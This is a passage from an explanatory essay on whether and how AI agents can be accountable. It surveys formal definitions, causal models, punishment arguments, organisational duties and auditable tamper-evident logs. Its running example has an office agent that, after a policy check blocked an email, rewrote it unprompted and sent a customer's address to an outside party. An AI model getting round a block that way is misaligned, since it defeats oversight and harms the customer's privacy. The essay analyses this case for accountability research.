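Whoever sets the scope decides how much accountability there is. If the scope is empty, no question creates an obligation, and the agent satisfies the definition without ever answering anyone. A short time limit has a similar effect. If Ms Okafor learns of the disclosure after five weeks, the officer's question is in scope, but "no answer" is a valid reply. Cranefield and Oren later suggest that norms determine what falls within the scope, which leaves open who makes the norms. If the company that runs the agent makes them, it can exclude questions it doesn't want the agent to answer.

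The definition also lets an agent hand over everything. If $R$ is the whole of $\tau$, nothing remains to establish the answer, so the reply is valid. Restricting $\tau$ to relevant facts ought to keep such a reply short, but Cranefield and colleagues leave open whether anyone can define relevance. If nobody can, $\tau$ is the full 30 days of records, and the officer would have to search them for the six facts about Ms Okafor.

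A more technical problem arises when the trace supports an answer in two separate ways. If we add a seventh fact, that the agent's sent folder contains a copy of the email with the address in it, the reply that cited facts 4 and 6 becomes invalid because it omits the copy, which establishes the answer by itself. A reply that cites only the copy is also invalid, because facts 4 and 6 together still establish the answer. To give a valid reply, the agent must cite the copy and at least one of the other two facts. In general, $R$ must include at least one fact from every set of facts that would be enough to establish the answer. This requirement makes it harder to conceal a second ground, but it also rejects replies that most people would consider good.

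A similar difficulty arises in law with the "but-for" test, under which something is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. In *Designing Accountable Systems*, Kacianka and Pretschner (2021) give the example of two drivers who collide at a junction. Alice was texting and Bob ran a red light. Without the texting, Bob would still have caused the crash, so the test implies that the texting was not a cause. They prefer a definition of causation by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl that can handle such cases. Under one version of it, we check whether the texting would have mattered if Bob had stopped.

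The definition is too lenient when an answer depends on several facts jointly. With the original six facts, the agent could cite fact 6 alone, that it sent the second draft. This is valid because the answer fails without that fact, but the officer learns very little from it unless they know what the draft contained.

The projection condition has a related gap, since it preserves answers but not the reasons for them. Suppose the officer may ask only which details left the company. An agent that always has a copy in its sent folder could then keep the copy and delete the rest. It would still have every answer, but it could no longer cite fact 4 or 6, so it could not give a valid reply.

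A stricter rule would solve most of these problems by requiring that the reasons establish the answer by themselves and that no smaller part of them be enough. Facts 4 and 6 together would pass, and so would the copy, but fact 6 alone and the whole trace would fail. The agent could then leave out a second ground, so the officer would have to ask whether there were others. That seems acceptable, because Cranefield and colleagues think the two sides will usually need a series of questions.

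### Which agents have such a trace

The definition assumes that the trace contains the facts on which the agent acted. This is realistic for belief-desire-intention agents. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) explains that these agents' plans determine how they act on their beliefs and goals. Each plan has conditions for its use. The software checks these conditions against the agent's beliefs when it chooses a plan, so it can record which conditions held.

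Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, shows how such an agent can answer "why" questions. The agent in his example wants coffee. It can go to the kitchen, which requires a staff card, to the office of a colleague called Ann, who must be in, or to a shop, which costs money. It fetches its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. Asked why it fetched its own card, it gives six reasons:

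- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

The agent finds these reasons by following the branches of its plans from the action up to the goal. If someone asks why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, it gives only two reasons, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it. It drops whatever the two options have in common, such as the wish for kitchen coffee. Asking a more specific question therefore excludes some of the reasons that Cranefield and colleagues rely on relevance to exclude. Winikoff also tested explanations on people and found no clear benefit from giving one. In some situations a full explanation was worse than none, which is another reason not to accept the whole trace as a reply.

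Language-model agents leave a log of tool calls, often with text the model wrote between them, rather than reasons stored in this form. People usually have to read all of it to find out what happened. To test a debugging tool, *AgentStepper* (2026) asked twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates to study a coding agent's record and answer 14 questions about it, such as what the agent was trying to do and whether it succeeded. In the software projects that *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) examines, agents write most of the code, and the only record is what the development platform happens to produce.

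For such an agent, the definition works reasonably well for questions about what it did. A log can establish that the second draft contained an address and that the agent sent it. The definition works less well for questions about why the agent kept the address. The model may have written "the courier needs the address", but no part of the program checked this statement before acting, whereas a belief-desire-intention agent would have checked a belief. The log would show only that the model wrote the sentence, and $\tau\models\sigma(q)$ does not establish whether it was the reason.

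Researchers have proposed richer records. *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025), a review of methods for running and monitoring agents, recommends saving the agent's internal state before each decision, modelled as beliefs, desires and intentions. The resources needed may restrict this to important or sampled tasks. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026) proposes a graph that links the user's goal to planning steps, decisions, tool calls, approvals and final actions, but treats building and searching such graphs as a research problem. Until such records exist, it may be more useful to reverse the projection condition, as Cranefield and colleagues also suggest, and ask which questions an agent can answer from the log it already keeps.

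### Accepted goals and composed accounts

The formula assumes that the agent owes somebody an answer. *Computational Accountability in MAS Organizations with ADOPT* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2018) addresses how the agent comes to owe one. MAS stands for multi-agent system, and ADOPT is the paper's protocol for taking on roles and goals. Three of the paper's five principles are the rules on roles, accepted goals and stated needs described earlier. The other two require that all the dealings for which agents may have to answer take place within one organisation, and that an agent know a role's powers before accepting it.

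The paper illustrates the difficulty with an example. Carol hires Bob to fill the holes in a room's walls and Alice to paint the walls white. Bob uses a dark filler because he has an open tin of it. Alice now needs twice as much paint and cannot do the job as agreed. Alice promised to do the job, Carol planned the work and Bob chose the filler, but nobody had told Bob what colour to use.

Under the protocol, Carol would first ask Alice to propose terms. Alice could offer to paint the room on condition that the walls were light, and Carol could accept. Once Carol had requested the work and Alice had agreed, Carol would owe Alice light walls, and Alice would owe Carol a white room only if she got them. The dark filler would then put Carol in breach and release Alice. If Alice had stated no condition, she would have to answer for the failure. This rule is clear, but it requires a lot of foresight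 from her, because most bricklayers use white filler and people seldom write down conditions that almost never change.

The rule that agents answer only for goals they have accepted protects them from blame for tasks they could not do, but it fits the email case badly. The office agent accepted the goal of sending an email and achieved it. The complaint is about harm to Ms Okafor, and the agent may never have accepted the goal of protecting her privacy. Baldoni and colleagues distinguish the expectation that an agent will do its task from the expectation that it will not hinder or harm others, and leave the second for later work. The protocol also relies on the agent to know which goals it can achieve, but a language model can write "I accept" without checking that it can.

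In later work, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in multi-agent organizations*, explain how one party can account for work that others did. Their example is a bakery with the workflow

$$(\text{knead}\wedge\text{set up oven})\cdot\text{bake}\cdot\text{sell},$$

where $\wedge$ joins tasks that can happen in either order and a dot means that one comes before the next. Mike kneads the dough, Bart sets up the oven and bakes, and Sheila sells the bread. A customer who has placed an order may ask Harold, the owner, about any part of the process. Harold does none of these tasks, so his promise to answer is worth something only if his employees must also answer to him.

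The agreements therefore form a tree. Harold's duty to account for the whole workflow divides into duties to account for its parts, until each branch ends with someone responsible for a single task. If the customer asks about the baking, Harold gets an account from Bart and passes it on. If the baking goes wrong, Harold gets the information he needs to fix it in the same way. The customer may ask again later, because giving one account does not end the duty.

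This would help with the question about what the approver saw. The office agent could not answer it, but could have if the approver had owed it an account of the approval. Baldoni and colleagues guarantee that an account can reach the person who asks if every branch of the tree is in place. However, their accounts are sequences of events, so the officer would learn that the colleague approved the email but not necessarily why.

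### Patterns of cause and effect

A third approach starts from causes, because nobody should have to answer for an outcome they could not affect. *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models* (Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner, 2020) represents a system as a set of variables joined by arrows. A structural causal model $(\mathcal U,\mathcal V,\mathcal F)$ consists of variables $\mathcal U$ that come from outside the model, variables $\mathcal V$ that the model explains, and functions $\mathcal F$ that determine each variable in $\mathcal V$ from the others. The arrows often show who could have affected what, even if nobody knows the functions.

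A definition of accountability then becomes a pattern to look for in the drawing. The simplest is

$$\text{agent}\rightarrow\text{mediator}\rightarrow\text{effect}.$$

When someone drives a car with power steering, for example, the driver is the agent, the steering system is the mediator and the angle of the wheels is the effect. Kacianka and Pretschner add a fourth variable, the account-taker. The other three variables may affect it, but it affects none of them.

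The pattern helps a designer decide what to log. Kacianka and colleagues consider a drone that crashes in bad weather. The weather influences the pilot's decision to fly. The weather and the pilot's type of permit together determine whether the flight is legal under the visibility limit, and the permit also influences the take-off. In this model, the weather and the permit do not confound the link between the pilot's decision and the crash. The only indirect path between the two runs through the legal visibility limit, where two arrows meet, and this blocks the path unless the analysis holds that variable fixed. The designer therefore only needs to log the pilot's decision, the take-off, the flight and the crash.

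Like the projection condition, this sets out what a designer may leave unrecorded, but for a narrower question. The four records can show that the pilot's decision led to the crash, but not whether the pilot was allowed to fly, which depends on the weather and the permit. An account-taker who wants to judge the pilot's conduct also needs records of the weather and the permit.

The choice of pattern can also change who has to answer. Kacianka and colleagues redraw the drone case using a RACI chart, a management tool that separates those who are responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. In their version, a commander consults meteorologists and orders the take-off, and the pilot obeys. If the drone crashes, the pilot is responsible for the task but the commander is accountable. The drawing lets people see and dispute such choices, but it cannot show which pattern is right.

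It also leaves out much of the relation between the two parties. Arrows show that an action can affect someone, but not that the person is allowed to ask about it. Kacianka and Pretschner give Bovens's definition the same pattern as one by political scientist Staffan Lindberg, although they read Bovens as requiring regular reports and Lindberg as letting the account-taker demand an account at any time.

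Few such models exist yet for language-model agents. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that assigning responsibility requires measuring how much each component contributed to a harm, and that no party currently produces the records needed to do this. This gap matters most when every component followed its rules and the harm came from how they combined, as may have happened with the policy check, the agent and the approver in the email case.

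Kacianka and his co-authors also changed their position on who can be the agent in the pattern. In 2020 they allowed a machine such as a drone or a robot to be the account-giver, and required only the account-taker to be a person or an organisation with legal standing. In 2021 Kacianka and Pretschner required the same of the account-giver, so software could cause harm but not be accountable for it.

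## The view that only people and organisations can be accountable

Kacianka and Pretschner concluded in 2021 that software can cause harm but only people and organisations can answer for it, which is the usual position in AI policy. On this view, a privacy officer who questions the office agent is collecting evidence, as a crash investigator does when reading a flight recorder. The company still has to account for the agent's actions.

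### A practice for constraining power

In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, Johnson (2022) starts from Bovens's definition but treats accountability as a social practice whose purpose is to constrain power. The practice rests on shared beliefs about who owes an explanation for what, and people maintain it by demanding explanations, listening to them and responding.

Treating accountability as a practice helps with cases where the two sides disagree about the duty to give an account. If accountability required agreement, a president could escape it by denying that the public is owed any explanation. Johnson sees such disputes as signs that a practice is still forming, and public demands can help to create the duty. For example, a company that answers complaints about pollution with a report on its charitable gifts avoids their subject but concedes that it owes the public a report.

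Johnson compares algorithms to the parts of a bridge. If a bridge collapses because a beam failed, investigators ask whether the manufacturer made the beam badly, the designers specified the wrong size, the builders installed it wrongly, or the operator let too much traffic cross. Each question is about whether someone's conduct met a standard, and investigators don't expect the beam to justify itself. Like the beam, an algorithm produces outcomes only in combination with what people do. According to Johnson, algorithms cannot have beliefs or obligations, explain their behaviour, respond to questioning or face consequences. Designers and users can, and they hold the power that needs constraining.

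Part of this list is out of date, because Johnson was writing about systems that help to decide loans and parole. Today's agents can produce explanations and respond to questioning, although their answers may not be reliable, so the argument now depends mainly on obligations and consequences. On obligations, Larry Medsker and Sumit Virmani argue in an essay on AIhub that people confuse two meanings of "autonomy". Engineers use the word for a system that works without human direction, while Kant used it for the capacity of rational beings to give themselves moral law. The office agent was autonomous in the engineers' sense when it rewrote the blocked email without being told to, but this does not show that it had obligations to anyone.

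### The argument from punishment

An agent cannot go to prison, pay a fine with its own money or feel remorse. Hu and Rong, in *Some[Body] Must Receive That Pain for Agent Accountability*, develop this into a fuller argument by asking what a sanction needs in order to work. They consider four traditional purposes of punishment:

- Deterrence requires someone who anticipates the punishment and changes course to avoid it.
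- Rehabilitation requires someone whose dispositions can improve.
- Retribution requires that whoever did the act also bears the punishment.
- Incapacitation requires that the restraint fall on whoever would otherwise offend again.

Hu and Rong argue that all four require something that persists from the act to the punishment and beyond. It must have a boundary, so that a sanction can fall on it and not on something else. Sanctions must have lasting, cumulative effects on it, and its later conduct must depend on those effects. Hu and Rong call the corrective signal "pain" but take no position on whether such a system would feel anything.

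Current agents do not meet these conditions. An agent combines a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) with instructions, tools, memory and login credentials, and its operator can easily copy, replace or reset most of these. If the company deletes the office agent as a punishment and then starts the same model with the same instructions under a new name, the new agent will have no trace of the punishment and will probably behave as the old one did.

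One objection is that companies have no bodies or feelings either, yet courts punish them. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum made this comparison in 1992, and several writers on robots have repeated it. In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?* (2019), Bhargava and Velasquez reply that corporations consist of people and act through them, while AI agents do not. This difference affects how punishment works. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that punishing a company gives its shareholders a reason to put checks on its managers. An AI agent contains no shareholders or managers, and its owner would pay any fine, so the owner would have the reason to change.

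### Four barriers

The other argument for this view is that blaming the agent shields people from accountability. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a society that relies on computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applied them to machine learning.

Nissenbaum called the first barrier "many hands". One team chooses the data, another trains a model, a different company builds a product on it, and somebody else monitors the product. A harm may start with any of them or with several together. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh studied such supply chains and found, according to a review in Jotwell, that there is often no single organisation that others can legitimately hold accountable for a result.

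"Bugs" are a barrier to accountability because developers can present errors as inevitable. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, since nobody expects a statistical model to be right every time. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94 per cent accuracy. If it misses a patient's tumour, the developers can say they expected some errors. But people judged that error rate acceptable and decided to use the system on patients.

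A third barrier is that people use the computer as a scapegoat. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which helped to cause the death but intended nothing. The temptation to blame the machine is greater with agents, because an agent can write an apology in the first person. "The agent disclosed the data" may be true of the email, but it leaves out who gave the agent access to customer records and who decided that one colleague's approval was enough.

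The fourth barrier is ownership without liability, where companies claim strong property rights over their software but disclaim responsibility for the harm it does. Their terms of service may exclude liability, and they may refuse independent audits on the grounds that their methods are trade secrets.

Blaming a person does not solve the problem, because companies can also scapegoat the user. Cooper and colleagues give the example of accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. Hu and Rong use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could not meaningfully control. The colleague who approved the office agent's email could end up in this position, particularly if the agent showed them only the finished text. Hu and Rong therefore want high-stakes agents to remain tied to people who have real control over them, who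 are liable in proportion to that control, and who have the authority to restrict or stop them.

To lower these barriers, Cooper and colleagues recommend clearer standards of care and audits at each stage of development. They also support strict liability, which makes whoever was best placed to prevent a harm pay for it without proof of fault. This would spare victims the cost of the harm even when so many people were involved that blame is hard to assign, but it would not by itself produce an account of what happened.

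### What organisations owe before, during and after

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, assigns accountability to people and organisations in its AI principles. Under the OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, "AI actors" should be accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems. The term refers to the organisations and individuals that develop, deploy or operate the software, not to the software itself. Their responsibilities depend on their roles, the context and the state of the art. They should manage risks at every stage and keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable so that they can respond to inquiries.

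The principle is general enough to suit almost any system, so it doesn't specify who should do what and when. The Alan Turing Institute's *Accountability in AI* gives more practical guidance to teams that build AI systems. It calls for a continuous chain of human responsibility from the first design steps to the outcomes, with competent people able to explain those outcomes in plain language.

The guidance distinguishes anticipatory accountability, before a system goes into use, from remedial accountability, afterwards. In its anticipatory example, a team decides which features of the data a model should use, and records who took part in the decision and why they made it. In the remedial example, a job applicant rejected by a CV-sorting system asks whether the system was biased. The organisation uses records from the earlier stage to show what it did to prevent bias, and explains which factors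 led to the rejection. The Turing Institute gives priority to anticipatory accountability because it can prevent harm.

This division depends on when a system goes into use, so it needs some adjustment for agents. An agent in use may take thousands of separate actions, each with its own before, during and after. The people who instruct it also influence each action much more than a job applicant influences a CV filter. In *LAAF*, a review of accountability for language-model applications, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) distinguish providers, who supply the model; integrators, who build tools and interfaces around it; deployers, who put it to work; and overseers. They note that providers and deployers keep changing a system after its release, so the version an inspector examines may not be the one running a week later. Someone has to track these changes while the agent works.

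In the email case, the duties could divide roughly as follows, with the company as both integrator and deployer:

| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Test the model and publish its known weaknesses | Announce changes to the model and watch for recurring failures | Explain faults in the model and correct them |
| Company | Decide which records the agent may read and which emails need approval | Keep a log and be ready to stop the agent | Answer the complaint, compensate those harmed and change the rules |
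| Employee using the agent | Give instructions within their own authority | Read drafts properly before approving them | Explain what they asked for and what they approved |

An opinion piece in Undark (2026) proposes an "answerability chain" that traces an agent's action back to the person who authorised it. The chain should show who authorised the agent's scope, who could have prevented the action and who must take responsibility afterwards. The piece presents these questions as leading to one person, but here they might lead to three: the manager who gave the agent access, the colleague who approved the email, and whoever runs the company. Such a chain would still help the recipient, who at present would not know whom to ask.

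### When there may be no one to answer

This view assumes that there is always a suitable person or organisation to hold accountable. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that in some arrangements there is none, and that accountability is then impossible.

They began with 472 records from a search for publications on AI and unaccountability. Screening and citation searches left 15 papers, in which they coded 315 passages. They then coded 248 passages from 27 interviews with AI professionals, which they had originally conducted for a broader project. Thirteen of the interviewees had a technical perspective, seven a legal one, and seven a sociotechnical one, meaning that they studied or worked on AI together with its social setting. The result was 20 conditions in nine categories, here in simplified wording:

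| Category | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Networks of actors | Responsibility spread within an organisation; responsibility spread across organisations; growing chains of models and agents; market power |
| Incapacity for sanctions | No legal personhood; no natural personhood; a flat assumption that sanctions are impossible |
| Regulatory gaps | Unclear or conflicting rules; practitioners who do not know the standards |
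| Obscure systems | Decisions nobody can explain; outcomes nobody can trace to a source |
| Moral incapacity | No capacity to understand or learn from consequences |
| Problems of time | Systems too fast or complex to oversee; oversight that decays as people and models change |
| Displaced accountability | Deflected blame; people who defer to the system; people who treat it as human; responsibility without authority |
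| Ideology | Claims that AI is inevitable or beyond control |
| Economic pressure | Profit before accountability |

Two conditions appeared only in the interviews. One was that practitioners do not know the standards that apply to them, and the other was the assumption that nobody can sanction an AI system. The first matters to regulators because a new standard will achieve little if the people building the systems have never heard of it.

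The conditions also reinforce each other. Nguyen and colleagues found eight such links between categories, each supported by at least three passages. For example, competition encourages companies to keep their systems secret, which makes the systems harder to understand and therefore to oversee. Earlier writers had mostly treated Nissenbaum's barriers one at a time.

### Whether "impossible" follows

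The claim that AI agents cannot be accountable draws on the philosopher John Searle. Someone is a company director only if an institution's rules make them one, however much they know about business. Nguyen and colleagues think being accountable is the same kind of status, which institutions give to those they expect to be able to explain themselves and face consequences. If nobody in an arrangement meets these requirements, nobody in it can be accountable.

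However, Nguyen and colleagues add that no effort can succeed *while the arrangement persists*, and that arrangements can change. This makes the claim much weaker than it sounds. If the company has put nobody in charge of the office agent, nobody can answer for it until the company appoints someone, which it could do at any time. They classify this condition as one that existing measures can resolve.

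Their supplementary material classifies all 20 conditions in this way. Existing measures could resolve three, ten would require new arrangements, such as different liability rules, and three fall partly into both groups. Only three are "conceptually unachievable", meaning that no arrangement would help: the AI's lack of legal personhood, natural personhood and moral capacities such as remorse. Legislators could grant an agent legal personhood, but Nguyen and colleagues think it would still lack the capacities that this status presupposes.

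Those three conditions all concern the AI as the one who answers. If we accept them, the agent cannot be accountable, but the company and its staff still can, because they can explain themselves and face penalties. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making people liable regardless of fault in such cases. They also put part of a fourth condition in this class, where regulation is fragmented or does not yet exist. That seems to be a mistake, since a legislature can pass a law.

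The same three conditions inflate the results of the 20-question test that Nguyen and colleagues built from their framework. One question is whether the AI system has the characteristics of a natural person, and the answer is no for any current system. The researchers detected 17 of the 20 conditions in OpenClaw, an open-source agent, but at least three of these would also be present in a well-run hospital. The interviews can show what professionals find difficult, but not that something is impossible.

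The framework is more useful as a warning about misdirected effort. Extra audits and explanations will not help if nobody has both the duty to answer and the authority to act, and will not help much if nobody knows who is running the agent.

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. They study loops in which people and AI agents react to each other. They require that individuals' shares of responsibility for an outcome add up to the whole, and that nobody's share exceed what they could foresee. Let $a$ be the autonomy of the least autonomous AI agent in the loop, on a scale from 0 to 1. It combines how far the agent acts without human approval with how far it forms its beliefs independently. In the model, no member of the loop can bear a share larger than $1-a$. If the smallest loop has $n$ members, full allocation therefore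 requires

$$n(1-a)\geq 1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad a\leq 1-\frac{1}{n}.$$

With three members, the limit is about 0.67. In an invented trading system with $a=0.70$, the members can bear at most $3\times 0.30=0.90$ of the responsibility, leaving at least a tenth that nobody bears. Tibebu and Shemtaga's 3,000 simulated systems confirmed that their calculations match the theory, but did not show that real systems behave this way.

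This impossibility also disappears if we change its assumptions by letting some responsibility go unassigned, reducing the agents' autonomy, or holding a group jointly responsible, as courts sometimes do with several defendants. The limit does not apply if people review an agent's output and nothing feeds back to the agent, because then there is no loop.

The assumption that responsibility must add up to a fixed total is also doubtful. Bhargava and Velasquez reject it for corporations, arguing that a bad outcome does not create a fixed amount of responsibility that somebody must bear. Accountability in Bovens's sense does not divide into shares, so after the bridge collapse the manufacturer and the builders can each owe a full account of their own conduct.

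### Correction instead of punishment

Those who think agents can be accountable reply that accountability often ends in correction. People can correct an agent by changing its instructions, restricting its access or withdrawing it from use. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, reports such an argument by the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders. They accept that current AI cannot be responsible for wrongdoing, because it lacks the relevant intentions, but they think it can be accountable because people can modify or delete it. They take a similar view of animals. One of Nguyen and colleagues' interviewees also compared AI to an animal, but to argue the opposite: if a dog bites you, you sue its owner. Both points hold for dogs, since the owner pays and the dog may have to wear a muzzle.

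Hu and Rong's own argument is compatible with this reply. They accept that others can incapacitate a system from outside, even if the sanction has little lasting effect within it. If the company removes the office agent's access to email, the agent cannot send another email, even if it has learned nothing. Copying can make correction easier, because an operator who controls every copy can restrict them all at once. Hu and Rong also set a higher standard than Bovens, who requires only that consequences be possible. A minister who resigns and never holds office again has faced a consequence, even if they learned nothing from it.

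Being correctable is not enough to make an agent accountable, though. When engineers replace a faulty beam, they have not held the beam to account. The case for agent accountability has to rest on the agent's ability, which a beam lacks, to take part in the exchange that leads to the correction. The agent answers questions, its answers affect the judgement, and the remedy addresses what the questioning revealed, as with the supply robot's rule about mapping flights in Cranefield and Oren's earthquake story.

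The agent's ability to answer still depends on somebody else. If the company deletes the office agent the day after the complaint, nobody can question it, but it would be odd to say that the agent, rather than the company, had failed in its duty. This seems to be the best argument for the view that only people and organisations can be accountable. Unlike the argument from punishment, it does not depend on whether an agent could ever feel remorse or learn from a penalty.

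As a compromise, the agent could give the account while a person or company bears the consequences. Bovens's definition assigns both to the same party, but organisations already separate them to some extent. An engineer may explain to an inquiry why a bridge failed, and the firm then pays. The engineer could lose their job or licence for lying, but the agent has nothing comparable to lose, so the company would have to check the agent's account and answer for any errors in it. The arrangement could then work well, because the privacy officer could question the agent in detail and Ms Okafor would have a company to claim against.

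### How much of the dispute is about the word

Some of the disagreement arises because people mean different things by "accountable". Lechterman uses a distinction by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. "Forensic accountability" means finding out who caused a bad outcome and assigning blame. "Agent accountability" arises when one party delegates a task to another and checks how well they did it, and the "agent" here can be anyone who acts for someone else. The office agent is a poor candidate for blame, but the company did delegate a task to it and can ask it for a report. Lechterman illustrates how people can use the word differently with the World Bank, which is highly accountable to the governments that authorise it but not to the people its decisions affect.

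The two sides also disagree less than their slogans suggest. Cranefield and Oren do not propose to release developers or companies from their duties, and Johnson accepts that information about how an algorithm works can help hold people to account. Neither side would object if the company used the agent's answers to investigate the email.

They do disagree about what the company owes to outsiders. If the agent is an account-giver in its own right, the company might claim to have met part of its duty by letting the recipient question the agent. On Johnson's view, this would meet none of that duty, because the company's decisions led to the agent handling the recipient's correspondence, and the company's power is what needs constraining. Johnson has the better argument, because the recipient needs someone who can change company policy and pay compensation, and the agent can do neither.

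The case for accountable agents is stronger inside the company. Managers may not know why the agent rewrote the email, and naming one of them as responsible will not tell them. Lechterman argues that AI cannot realistically be accountable to anyone else unless it is accountable to its designers and operators. The company owes the recipient an answer, but it can give a good one only if it can reliably find out what the agent did.

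## The view that accountability rests on records

A company can find out what its agent did by asking the agent or by reading a record that the agent did not write. Supporters of a third view think such records matter more than who gives the account. Whether the agent, a manager or a lawyer answers the complaint about the email, the recipient needs some way to check the answer.

Kroll's *Accountability in Computer Systems* (2020) starts from a simple version of this view, in which accountability means keeping records of what a system did so that someone can review it later. The records must match what happened, and nobody may alter them before the review. The reviewer, and anyone who relies on the reviewer's judgement, must also be able to see that both conditions hold.

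Kroll illustrates the difficulty with a lottery. A program that picks a winner at random is easy to write and inspect, but its operator can run it a million times in private and publish the run in which a friend wins. The code is correct and the record of that run is accurate, but outsiders cannot see the other runs. A log of the email case would have the same fault if it started with the second draft.

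Records also help where nobody can write a complete rule in advance. Engineers can specify the weight a bridge must bear and check the design before building it, but informed consent is much harder to specify, so people judge particular cases afterwards and need evidence to do it. Similarly, no company can list everything an email should not disclose.

Kroll does not think records are enough. They achieve little if nobody reads them or acts on them, and only a person or an organisation can be answerable. So the view that accountability rests on records is compatible with the view that only people and organisations can be accountable. It mainly adds that they need records to be accountable.

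### What an auditor has to establish

*Auditable Agents* contains a much more detailed version. Its central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, the property of leaving enough trustworthy evidence for someone else to reconstruct and judge what happened. The paper works backwards from the verdict an auditor should be able to reach, which has five parts:

$$V=(s,\;c,\;\nu,\;r,\;\sigma)$$

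| Part | Meaning | What the record needs |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ | The action | Every action that a rule might cover, in enough detail to reconstruct it |
| $c$ | The context | The phases around the action, including blocks, retries and approvals |
| $\nu$ | Compliance or violation | Every field that the rule depends on |
| $r$ | The responsible party | The chain from the tool back to whoever started the task |
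| $\sigma$ | Integrity | Protection against later changes |

Each part can fail even when the others don't. A log might show that the agent queried a database but omit the query and the data that came back, so nobody could reconstruct the action. The paper therefore measures both the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the share of necessary details that are kept for each.

To assess context, the paper measures the share of phases that the log covers and adds up the length of the missing ones, because a missing phase might be one step or a thousand. To assess responsibility, it checks whether the log preserves the whole chain. If one agent delegates a task to another, which uses a third-party add-on to fetch private data, a log that names only the second agent would not show who started the task or who chose the add-on.

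An organisation decides how high each score must be for its system to count as auditable. *Auditable Agents* gives no guidance on setting these thresholds, so an organisation could choose ones it already meets.

### What one missing field does

The paper restricts compliance to rules that software can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval from a user". Checking a log against such a rule has three possible results: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the log is insufficient to decide (written $\bot$).

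Let $F_\pi$ be the set of fields that rule $\pi$ requires, and $S_\pi$ the steps that could provide evidence about it. Let $\widehat F(s_i;\mathcal L)$ be the fields about step $s_i$ that someone can recover from the log $\mathcal L$. The paper's main proposition is:

$$\exists f\in F_\pi\;\;\forall s_i\in S_\pi:\; f\notin\widehat F(s_i;\mathcal L)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi(\mathcal L)=\bot$$

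If a required field is missing from every relevant step, nobody can decide whether the agent followed the rule. The proof is short because the paper defines a rule as decidable only when the recovered fields include all the required ones. This matters in practice because a company can log millions of events and still be unable to check a rule if its log format lacks one required field.

Suppose the log of the email case has only two entries. At 9.02 the agent read Ms Okafor's record, and at 9.10 it sent an email, with the text attached, to an outside address. The log omits the blocked attempt at 9.04 and has no field for the approval at 9.08. An auditor wants to check three rules:

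- The agent may write only to addresses on an approved list. The auditor can decide this from the address and the list.
- An outside email that contains customer data needs a colleague's approval before it goes out. The auditor cannot decide this. The log would look the same with or without an approval.
- After a block, the agent must consult a person before it tries again. The auditor may wrongly conclude that this rule never applied, because the log contains no sign of a block.

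Leaving an attempt out of the record is more dangerous than leaving a field out of an entry, because it can make a violation look like compliance. *Auditable Agents* acknowledges that its measure of context cannot by itself distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. It suggests marking when each phase begins and ends, but leaves the problem unsolved.

The definition is also too strict for rules with several parts. Suppose a rule requires outside emails to have approval and to contain no phone numbers, and the records have no approval field. If an email contains a phone number, the agent broke the rule whether or not anyone approved it, but the definition still makes the rule undecidable. Splitting the rule in two solves this.

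A more serious limitation is that software may not be able to determine whether the email disclosed private data, as the recipient says, by looking up a field. The paper leaves rules of this kind, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer, to future research. A person could still read the logged email and judge it, so the record is necessary even where automatic checking fails.

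### Protecting the log

The recipient has little reason to trust a log that the company can secretly edit. *Auditable Agents* distinguishes four levels of protection. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. At level 1, the log is append-only, so no one can delete or reorder entries, but the entries are not cryptographically linked.

A hash-chained log, at level 2, does tie them together. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and even a small change to the text produces a different code. The software computes each entry's code from the entry $e_i$ and the code before it:

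$$h_i=H(e_i,\,h_{i-1})$$

If somebody deletes the record of the blocked attempt, the codes after it no longer match. They could recompute all the later codes to hide the deletion, so it helps if someone outside the company holds a copy of a recent code.

At level 3 the system also signs entries with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Only two of the approaches that the paper surveys protect their records cryptographically or make tampering evident. A signature does not show that an entry is true or that every event was logged, and one added later cannot show that the log was intact before then. A company that holds the secret key could also sign a false log.

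Mih, Sato and colleagues (2026) address this last problem in *Agent Accountability*, a draft they submitted in July to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. They distinguish records that only the agent or its operator vouches for from records registered with an outside service. The service issues a receipt, which lets someone who trusts neither the agent nor its operator check that the record existed when the receipt was issued and has not changed since.

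The draft sorts the evidence about an action into four questions: whether the agent had permission, which person authorised the action, what the agent did, and whether the surrounding software enforced the rules. A hash of the action links the answers, so different organisations can supply them and others can check each one separately.

Only the part on human authorisation is worked out in detail. A named person signs the exact content of an action before it happens. Checking software must reject a signature for different content, a signature reused for another action, and approval given afterwards but presented as if given before. If the colleague in the email case had signed the first draft, the signature would not cover the second, nor would it show that the colleague had read what they signed. The sections on the other three questions still contain placeholders, and the document is a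 draft that expires on 6 January 2027.

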